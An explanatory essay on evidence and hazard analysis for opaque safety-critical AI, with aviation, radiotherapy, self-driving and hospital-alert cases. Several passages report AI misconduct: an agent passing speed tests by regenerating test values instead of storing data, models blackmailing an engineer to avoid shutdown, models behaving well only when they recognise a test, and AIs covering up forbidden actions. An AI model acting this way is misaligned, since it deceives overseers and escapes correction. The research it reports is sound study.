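# Evidence, ethical risk and contingency planning for safety-critical AI that cannot be fully understood

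## What it means for a system to work as intended

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do other grave harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the United States' main scientific advisory body, lists aircraft flight controls, train brakes, radiotherapy machines and emergency call lines as examples. Software has controlled such systems directly since about 1980, and some, from medical imaging to self-driving cars, now use machine learning. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the software's answers fit a body of examples, so nobody writes the rules the software follows.

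Engineers in these fields practise assurance, which means using evidence to justify a claim that harmful failures will be rarer than a stated limit. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) holds that a rational person depends on a system only with evidence that its benefits far outweigh its risks. Much of the traditional evidence comes from understanding how the system works inside. Engineers lack that evidence for opaque software, whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading how it works. They are often left with a statement that the system "works as intended", which can mean several quite different things.

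### One intention on its way into use

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a building that only authorised people should be able to enter. A computer cannot observe directly whether someone is authorised, so the engineers program it to unlock the door when someone enters a valid password. This rule assumes that people with passwords will remember them and keep them private, which may be true in an office. In a care home for the elderly, where residents forget their passwords and share them, the same program would still run correctly, but anyone could get into the building.

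*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a requirement, which describes how the world should be, from a specification, which describes what the machine does where it meets the world. In its example of a zoo turnstile, the requirement is that entries never exceed payments, but the computer cannot detect an entry. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. The specification must therefore be limited to those events and actions, and somebody must argue, from facts about turnstiles, that a machine obeying it will keep out people who have not paid. A visitor who jumps over the barrier without paying violates the requirement even if the program has no flaws.

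Suppose the care home now replaces its keypad with a camera and a model trained to recognise faces. Some residents have dementia and could walk out into traffic, so the door has become safety-critical. Someone who reports that it works as intended could mean any of these:

- The managers want the right thing. They may not. If they want to keep in residents who are free to leave, a perfect door will do it.
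- The written requirement captures what they want. "Open only for faces on the staff list" leaves out the fire alarm.
- The software meets the requirement. It recognised every carer in the supplier's test photographs.
- The building resembles the one the supplier had in mind. Daylight photographs reveal little about a corridor on a winter afternoon.
- People use the door as the supplier expected. A carer with a meal trolley props it open with a chair.

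The supplier's test mainly covers the software, the third item. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names three gaps the test can leave. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the testers assumed and the real ones ("model" here means a picture of the world, not a machine-learning model). An evaluation gap exists when the test passes software that breaks the written requirement even under the assumed conditions.

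In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test, but it stored nothing and instead regenerated the test's predictable values on the fly. Nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep what its users supply. A mathematical proof that the software meets its requirements would not have helped, because a proof can close only the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed, partly because people often discover what they want only when they see the system do something else. Their argument concerns certainty and does not rule out making the gaps much smaller.

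### The basic terms

The definitions of fault, error, failure and assurance below come from *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). All the examples concern the care-home door.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical system | A system whose failure can kill, injure or do other grave harm | The door, once it stands between a confused resident and a busy road |
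| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A car hits a resident who has wandered out |
| Hazard | A state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm | The door is unlocked at night with no carer nearby |
| Risk | How likely a harm is, combined with how severe it is | A serious injury about once in twenty years |
| Fault | The flaw or breakdown that causes a failure | The training photographs included almost no faces lit from behind |
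| Error | An incorrect value or state inside the system | The software has matched a resident's face to a nurse's record |
| Failure | A departure from specified or expected behaviour | The door unlocks for the resident |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its requirements | Testing that the door opens for listed staff and for nobody else |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements are right for the real use | Asking carers and a fire officer whether "staff only" is the right rule |
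| Operating domain | The conditions for which the makers designed the system | Indoor lighting, uncovered faces, one person at a time |
| Assurance | Justifying, with evidence, a claim that harmful failures will be rarer than a stated limit | A reasoned case that the door will open wrongly less than once in a million approaches |

Usage varies, which can easily confuse a buyer comparing two suppliers' documents. In the table, a fault produces an error, which may then produce a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a different international vocabulary, in which the error comes first (it may be a person's mistake) and the fault is how that error appears in the software. The meaning of "hazard" also varies. Under the machinery standard ISO 12100, as summarised in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled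 Robot Systems* (2026), a hot surface is already a hazard, and a hazardous situation begins when a person comes within reach of it. The table's sense is closer to the one in *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, where the hazard is a delivery robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, a condition that is necessary for a crash but does not always lead to one.

Safety is a matter of degree. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between military and commercial service. Engineers can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear.

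Verification and validation call for different skills. Easterbrook divides them into four checks, two for each. Verification involves checking whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether that specification, given the assumptions about the world, would satisfy the requirements. Validation involves checking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the setting. A computer could conceivably perform the first verification check, but not the two validation checks, which nobody ever quite finishes.

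The operating domain tends to get less attention than it deserves. Without one, a safety claim can't be tested because it doesn't specify the conditions under which it should hold. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose AI models have this problem because they have so many possible uses that assessing their risks is intractable until someone specifies a particular use.

### Why reliability is not safety

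Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define AI reliability as dependable performance of an intended function, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Whether a system is reliable therefore depends on how its function is defined. If a door's function is to stay shut to unlisted faces, a door that never opens for one is perfectly reliable, even when it traps residents in a fire.

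A system can be reliable without being safe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. A gun fired in a large deserted area, pointing away from the shooter, is reliable and safe. In a crowded shopping mall, the same gun is just as reliable but no longer safe. A chemical plant can produce its chemicals without interruption while polluting its surroundings. Raising reliability can even reduce safety, as in an example of Leveson's that *Safety* retells. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the higher pressure causes more damage. A valve that releases gas early improves safety more, even with thinner walls.

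Accidents can also happen when no component, examined on its own, appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action on the machine.

Engineers write both system requirements and safety requirements. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for its next turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force a road user moving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner harder than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still run cyclists off the road. Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse the two when they equate safety with a system meeting its intent, because the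 intent itself may cause the harm.

Not everyone separates reliability sharply from safety. Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to include unsafe actions and breaches of privacy or policy. A system that was reliable under that definition would be much safer, but it would still protect people only from the harms that someone had thought to include.

### Two kinds of opacity

Some software is opaque because it learned its behaviour from data. According to the National Academies, people can see that a large neural network extracts informative features from images, but can hardly determine what those features are or where they stop applying. So nobody, whether maker or buyer, can look inside the network for errors or for situations that the training data left out.

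Nobody can write a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a system on examples instead, which also makes it harder to understand. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that this conflicts with ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which assumes that every component has a complete specification. A training set falls short of one because it covers only the cases in it, whereas a specification can cover an unlimited number. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts the freedom from explicit specification as the method's strength, but warns that the implementation then diverges from what was intended.

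Developers can write requirements that capture part of what they intend. One example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify the pedestrian" into a rule that the box the software draws around a person may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. A tester can measure whether the software follows this rule, but following it may not amount to noticing a child behind a parked van. The guidance calls the difference between the rule and the intended behaviour a "semantic gap".

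Other software is opaque because someone keeps it secret, or because nobody on the project has read it. A vendor may sell a program without its source code. A team that needs only a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library. Bloomfield and Rushby use the library as an example of code that no requirement called for, and they say engineers should show that all such code has no unacceptable effect. Critical industries have dealt with bought-in components for years, under labels such as "software of uncertain pedigree", mostly by surrounding them with parts that limit the damage the components can cause.

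When conventional code is closed, the knowledge an engineer lacks exists or could be produced, because a contract, an audit or a regulator's order can give the source to someone able to analyse it. Full access to a learned model provides an enormous table of numbers, which is useful for some kinds of testing but is no substitute for a design that a person can follow. A commercial model that customers can reach only over the internet is closed and also lacks such a design, and access would solve only the first problem.

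### Ethical risk without a malfunction

An AI system can pose ethical risks as well as risks of injury. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that a stakeholder will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. Stakeholders are the people and groups who can affect the system or be affected by it. Under this definition, a person or an organisation fails, so an ethical risk can exist even when the machine has no fault.

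Self-driving taxis in a suburb illustrate ethical risk. Passengers choose to ride, and the company answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers also bear a risk from the cars, but they never agreed to it and cannot refuse it, short of campaigning for a ban. Within the limits of traffic law, the company alone decides how its cars behave. Because it exposes people to a risk over which they have no say, it owes them duties to reduce that risk and to account for it, even if every car performs to specification and hits nobody. The ethical risk is that the company may neglect those duties.

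A British standard for robots defines ethical risk more narrowly, by the probability of "ethical harm", which covers psychological, social and environmental damage. Douglas and colleagues object that harms and wrongs do not always coincide. A reckless driver who hits nothing, for example, may have wronged others without harming them. They warn that stretching "harm" to cover every wrong would hide the cases where the two differ. The care home has such a case, because a faultless door keeps in a resident who is entitled to leave. The wider definition of ethical risk is harder to measure against, because people can identify a breach of duty only after they have settled who owes what to whom, while injuries can simply be counted.

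### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out how engineers traditionally build something like an autopilot. In simplified form:

1. Describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the crew, the sensors and how often they fail.
2. State the system requirements as effects on that environment, such as holding altitude within a given range.
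3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements that constrain the system and limit how often it may fail.
5. Validate those requirements against every hazard, including new ones that the safeguards bring with them. A fire-suppression system can itself fail.
6. Specify how the system will work. *Hard for learned software.*
7. Implement it, and verify that specification and implementation satisfy the safety requirements. *Hard for learned software.*
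8. Assemble the assurance case, a written argument that all of this justifies the claim of safety.

Steps 6 and 7 are hard for learned software because they require detailed knowledge of how it works, which is not available. For closed conventional software, the vendor can do these steps, but the buyer cannot check them. Steps 1 to 5 are hard for the maker of a foundation model, a general model that others build into many different products, because the maker does not know where it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must do those steps themselves. An organisation that adapts a foundation model for its own wards or offices may become one of these developers.

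According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, and all trace back to step 5, sometimes with earlier steps involved. This record comes from conventional software, which the aviation industry knows how to verify, slowly and at great expense, so it doesn't show that step 7 matters little. For learned software, Bloomfield and Rushby would move part of the verification into operation by adding a guard, which is a simpler, separate mechanism that checks the system as it runs and blocks dangerous actions. Engineers can then concentrate on gathering strong evidence that the guard works, provided that checking an action is easier than choosing one.

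## Why the assumption fails

As the care-home door example showed, assuming that a system works as intended means assuming that its requirements are right, that its software meets them, and that its surroundings are like those its makers planned for. With learned software, it also means assuming that what the software learned in training carries over to new cases.

If these four assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%. This figure is only an illustration, because the assumptions are rarely independent. A rushed or secretive organisation tends to do several things badly. But a person can be fairly confident in each assumption and still have little reason to risk a life on all four being true.

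This section gives one case for each assumption. The first two involve no machine learning, but MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) covers older and simpler automation alongside modern AI because its lessons still apply. Engineers could read the code in both cases, an advantage they lack with learned software.

### Wrong requirements: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it aerodynamically unstable in some critical situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off.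 In both cases, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise the nose. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation, blames faulty assumptions about how quickly they would respond. Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Official guidance was based on a response time of about four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot took about ten to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, with a catastrophic result.

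Bloomfield and Rushby trace all modern aircraft accidents to poorly validated requirements and call the 737 MAX crashes a typical but egregious example. Civil aviation has a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, yet nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. When the software received a reading that the nose was too high, it lowered the nose, as its designers intended. Checking the code more carefully would not have revealed that the reading might be false or that the crew might not react in time.

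The House investigators also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so the requirements were not the only problem. But even if it had met them all, a single broken sensor could still have activated it.

Both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, have suggested that the certification followed the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists organisational causes: production pressure from competition with Airbus, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. A certificate shows that somebody checked a system against a set of rules, but it can still be wrong if the regulator accepted mistaken assumptions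 from the applicant.

### Faulty code and misplaced confidence: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger beam, and equipment in the beam's path to spread and weaken it before it reaches the patient. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction the operator completed within that time. The machine could then fire the stronger beam with none of the protective equipment in place. Operators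 who typed slowly rarely triggered the fault, so the danger grew as operators gained practice and typed faster.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. Separate hardware blocked the beam when the settings did not match, so the fault hurt nobody and went unnoticed. AECL left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and the wrong type of treatment at four in a billion. If the first figure means a probability per treatment, a clinic giving a thousand treatments a day would expect one such error in about 270,000 years. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis had excluded programming errors, the kind of failure that later killed people, on the grounds that testing had already reduced them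 and that software does not wear out. It therefore estimated only how often the computer's hardware might break.

This confidence persisted after the accidents began. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch, redesigned the parts around it and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses in Tyler happened the following year.

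Bloomfield and Rushby's observation about aircraft would be a poor guide here, because AECL had nothing like aviation's process for finding faulty code. Someone buying AI for a hospital or a council should ask whether the supplier's process is more like aviation's or AECL's.

### Surroundings the software could not handle: the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

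The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, about 110 metres from her, and could have stopped in roughly 40 metres without exceeding the braking limits in its software. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times, and classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact.

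Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it predicted she would stay where she was. If it kept the same classification for a moment, it predicted she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would. For at least the first three seconds, none of its predictions put her in the Volvo's path, although she was walking towards it the whole time.

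Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So when the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. If the car could no longer avoid the collision by then, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

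Uber could have foreseen these surroundings. It had limited its tests in Tempe to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour and most weather, and had set no limits on lighting. The crash happened within this operating domain. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the *anticipated* risk from its software's limitations.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture contributing. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes from Leveson's work the lesson that operator error is a product of its environment. Uber had created much of that environment. According to Fortune (2019), it had cut its crews from two people to one less than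 five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber and Boeing both relied on untested predictions about people as much as on their software. Uber needed its operator to stay alert through long, uneventful drives, and Boeing needed its pilots to diagnose a system they had never heard of.

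### Training that does not carry over

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual road user. Developers of learned software face this problem constantly because they often repair a failure by training on examples of it, and the repair may not work for cases much different from those examples.

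Some of the most detailed evidence comes from alignment training, which is meant to make an AI model behave as its developers want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to fix this, mostly on older Claude models.

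Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in their test and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits of the model, although the test results alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

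Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a less obvious method, training the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of those documents resembled the test. Some training therefore carries over, but the researchers admit that they do not fully understand why. A developer has to find out whether it does by testing on cases that differ from the training.

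Such tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents had a large advantage because people had already identified these problems and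 knew how to measure them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

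None of these experiments involved a flight control or a medical device, and the percentages will not transfer to one. But the experiments still give buyers a reason to ask, when a supplier says it has trained a fault away, how the system performs on related cases that the supplier kept out of the training.

### Why people keep assuming that AI works

Non-technical managers often have no direct way to tell whether an AI system works. Some assume that it does, and others assume, without seeing evidence, that someone on the project has already allowed for its failures. They may not know how much open-source code the product contains. Once an organisation trusts a system, it can treat complaints as evidence against the people complaining, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that its faulty Horizon software had reported in error.

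Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI assume, as its promoters do, that it works. In their view, debates about ethics often skip the prior question of whether a system does anything useful. Audits of AI hiring tools, for example, typically check whether the tool selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely check whether its scores predict job performance. If the scores are meaningless, making them fair across groups only gives everyone an equal chance in an arbitrary selection. A right to an explanation has a similar weakness when it is meant to help people do better next time, because explaining a model's decision doesn't help them if the model's reasons are useless.

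To show how systems fail, Raji and colleagues sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 into four groups:

| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that make no sense, or for which adequate data does not exist | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, for which the state threw out two-thirds of its records because of errors |
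| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unexpected uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False, inflated or misleading claims about what a product can do | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police at a confidence setting of 80% or 85%, then said that police should use at least 95% |

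Impossible tasks should be added to the four assumptions at the start of this section. Testing and retraining cannot fix a system meant to read criminality from faces, so a buyer should first ask whether the task is possible. The groups also overlap. Raji and colleagues list the Uber crash under missing safety features and argue that the lack of safeguards was more serious than the software's failure to detect a pedestrian.

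Their evidence shows how varied the failures are but gives little indication of how common they are. They took the cases from a database of AI incidents and controversies and kept only those in which the technology had failed, so the collection cannot support their opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work". That would require knowing how many systems work well. They also slightly overstate the neglect, as they partly acknowledge, because American guidance on medical software and the draft EU AI Act did ask for evidence of performance.

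In 2022 they called the fear of losing control of highly capable AI "extremely premature", since AI would first have to work. That judgement has aged badly, because the attacks that Lindsey describes required considerable competence. A system can now be good at a difficult task and still do something that nobody wanted, so evidence that it works no longer shows even that it does what its makers intended.

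### "All engineering rests on assumptions"

An engineer might object that nobody could build anything under these standards. A bridge designer takes the strength of steel from a table and has no time to test every beam. Even if the designer did, someone would have to check the testing machine too. Even in aviation, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods for checking code as quite elementary, mostly reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. It seems unfair to hold AI to a standard that aircraft do not meet.

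But the table of steel strengths summarises many tests of the same kind of steel, and the designer adds a safety margin. A new AI product has no such record to support the claim that "the system works as intended". That claim is also the conclusion the engineering is supposed to support, so someone who assumes it at the start has no reason to do the engineering.

Engineers in critical industries also write down their assumptions about a system's surroundings so that other people can challenge them. If they cannot describe the surroundings well enough, they may simplify them, or define a safe region and make the system stay inside it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, operators can monitor a nuclear reactor with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling everything that happens in the core. The operators still assume that those are the right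 measurements, but that assumption is much smaller and easier to test.

The objection is right that some assumptions always remain, and writing them down does not make them true. The simulator run showed that a pilot might need ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and the aircraft went into service anyway. Stating an assumption protects people only if someone has the job of testing it and the authority to stop the project if it is wrong.

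### "It is already safer than people"

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that once a system is safer than the average person, those who demand more proof are letting people die for the sake of paperwork. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, and the NTSB told the Senate that most of these deaths can be linked directly to human error. If a driving system would prevent a tenth of those road deaths, each year of delay would mean more than 3,600 avoidable deaths. Governments let teenagers drive after a short test, without requiring a safety case.

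That is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but it depends on the claim that most needs evidence, which is that the system is "safer than the average person". Fatal crashes are rare per mile driven, so a small fleet can operate for a long time without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers. The comparison with teenagers does not help much either. An examiner who watches a teenager stop for one pedestrian can reasonably expect her to recognise a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle. Uber's software could detect and classify pedestrians, but it failed to recognise one who was pushing a bicycle.

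What the system would replace also matters. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages. The NTSB testified that collision-avoidance technology could also reduce deaths, and the Volvo in Tempe came with such technology, which Uber had turned off. A fair comparison would therefore be with a person driving an ordinary new Volvo, who would be much harder to beat than the average driver.

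Averages can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. A new system cuts deaths in cars to 45 but raises deaths on foot to 35. The total falls by a fifth, so the system is safer on average, but pedestrians, who never chose to use it, are 75% more likely to die. These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar from other uses of AI. Raji and colleagues cite facial recognition that fails on the faces of darker-skinned women, and a hospital algorithm whose errors fall mostly on Black and lower-income patients. A system with a good overall record can also repeat a specific dangerous error, as when Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses.

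Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but all of Uber's Volvos of that model ran the same software on the night of the crash, so any of them might have failed in the same way. A company that expands its fleet before finding such a flaw puts the flaw in every car it adds.

None of this justifies keeping a system off the road until someone has ruled out every possible failure. If there is good evidence that it would save many lives overall, and no sign that it makes a particular group much worse off, there is a strong case for starting limited use while engineers study the rarer risks. Uber had neither that evidence nor a formal safety plan when it sent its cars out in Tempe.

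## Finding out who could be harmed and how

Before a team collects evidence that a system is safe, it needs to know which harms the evidence should show to be unlikely. Engineers call the search for these harms hazard analysis. The team defines the system's boundary, lists the people the system affects and those who make decisions for them, lists the possible harms, traces their causes, ranks the harms and makes someone responsible for each. Most teams repeat these steps, because tracing a cause often reveals someone missing from the first list.

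### A hospital buys a sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital admits 20,000 patients a year. About 1,200 of them have sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill if doctors do not treat it quickly. The hospital buys software that reads each patient's electronic record and alerts the ward nurse when the patient may have sepsis. The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether to give antibiotics.

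The software is closed. The vendor will say only that it learned from other hospitals' records, that it catches 80% of sepsis cases, and that it wrongly flags 15% of other patients. If both percentages hold at this hospital, a year looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Patients without sepsis | 2,820 | 15,980 | 18,800 |
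| All patients | 3,780 | 16,220 | 20,000 |

Only about one flagged patient in four has sepsis, and the staff deal with roughly ten flagged patients a day.

The vendor's claim doesn't show how early the software catches a case, so an alert that arrives after a doctor has started treatment may count as a success. It also doesn't show how many of the 240 missed patients would be harmed. Nurses were finding sepsis before the hospital bought any software, and they will still find many of these cases if they keep looking.

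### Drawing the boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby blame many failures of complex systems on drawing the system's boundary around the mechanism and its direct users but leaving out the surrounding organisation. A vendor would naturally make this mistake by drawing the boundary around its own software. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to make the mistake more common, because software that can handle ordinary language spreads further into an organisation than anyone planned.

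Dobbe suggests including the conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers can influence. At the hospital, these include the laboratory's link to the patient records, the number of nurses on the night shift and the terms on which the vendor may update the software. How ill patients are on arrival is left out because the hospital cannot control it.

An analysis with a narrow boundary can miss the people who suffer most. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials using a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the analysis should have covered what a wrong classification does to a family's finances and health. Had designers looked at those effects, they would have had a strong reason to give families a proper way to contest the decision.

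Wide boundaries take longer to analyse, so most teams compromise. Thomas, Kim and colleagues analysed the alert software in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (2025). To finish within their contract, they concentrated on the clinicians, the health IT team, the alerts and the electronic record. They still drew the vendor, the regulators and the insurers on their diagram, so a reader can see where the detailed analysis stopped. If every cause on a team's list is a software fault, the boundary is probably too narrow.

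### Who is exposed and who decides

Douglas and colleagues distinguish between people who make decisions about a risk, people exposed to it and people who benefit from it. One person may play several of these roles. For the sepsis alert, a first attempt might look like this:

| Group | Decisions | Exposure | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | None | A missed or late alert | Earlier treatment |
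| Patients flagged without sepsis | None | Unneeded tests and antibiotics | Little |
| Patients in neighbouring beds | None | A longer wait while the nurse checks a false alarm | None |
| Nurses and doctors | How to respond to each alert | Extra work, and blame for mistakes | Help in spotting sepsis |
| Hospital managers | Purchase, staffing and ward rules | Complaints and lawsuits | Possibly fewer deaths and lower costs |
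| The vendor | Design and updates | Lost contracts and lawsuits | Fees |

All the patients are exposed to risks without having any say in the decisions, like pedestrians who share a street with self-driving taxis. Patients in neighbouring beds are the easiest to overlook because nothing has gone wrong in their own records.

A team that fills in this table by itself will mostly write down its own guesses. Vallor's *Ethical Toolkit*, a guide from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, recommends asking which people's interests the team has assumed without consulting them, and who might use the product in unintended ways. In one of its invented examples, a company designs an app to help young autistic people in social settings, then realises that it never asked whether they wanted one. It invites young activists and care professionals to a meeting and learns that several planned features may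 not help all users.

The hospital should ask former sepsis patients, night nurses and interpreters who the software could harm and how. An interpreter might point out that staff record fewer symptoms for patients who speak little English, so the software has less data about them. Only testing can show whether the alerts work less well for these patients, but testers will not look for the difference unless someone has named the group.

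### Listing the harms

Thomas and colleagues began with losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable. Their list starts with a patient's death or serious injury and also includes staff burnout, damage to the hospital's reputation, fewer patients treated and unaffordable costs. Burnout belongs on the list because it is bad in itself and leads to other losses when exhausted nurses leave and the wards are short of staff.

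To find harms specific to AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend imagining how a person might do a similar job badly or maliciously. A person hired to watch patient records might doze off, raise too many false alarms, take some patients' symptoms less seriously than others' or gossip about a diagnosis. Each of these failures has a counterpart in software. They think Microsoft could have used this method to foresee what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft had to shut it down within a day.

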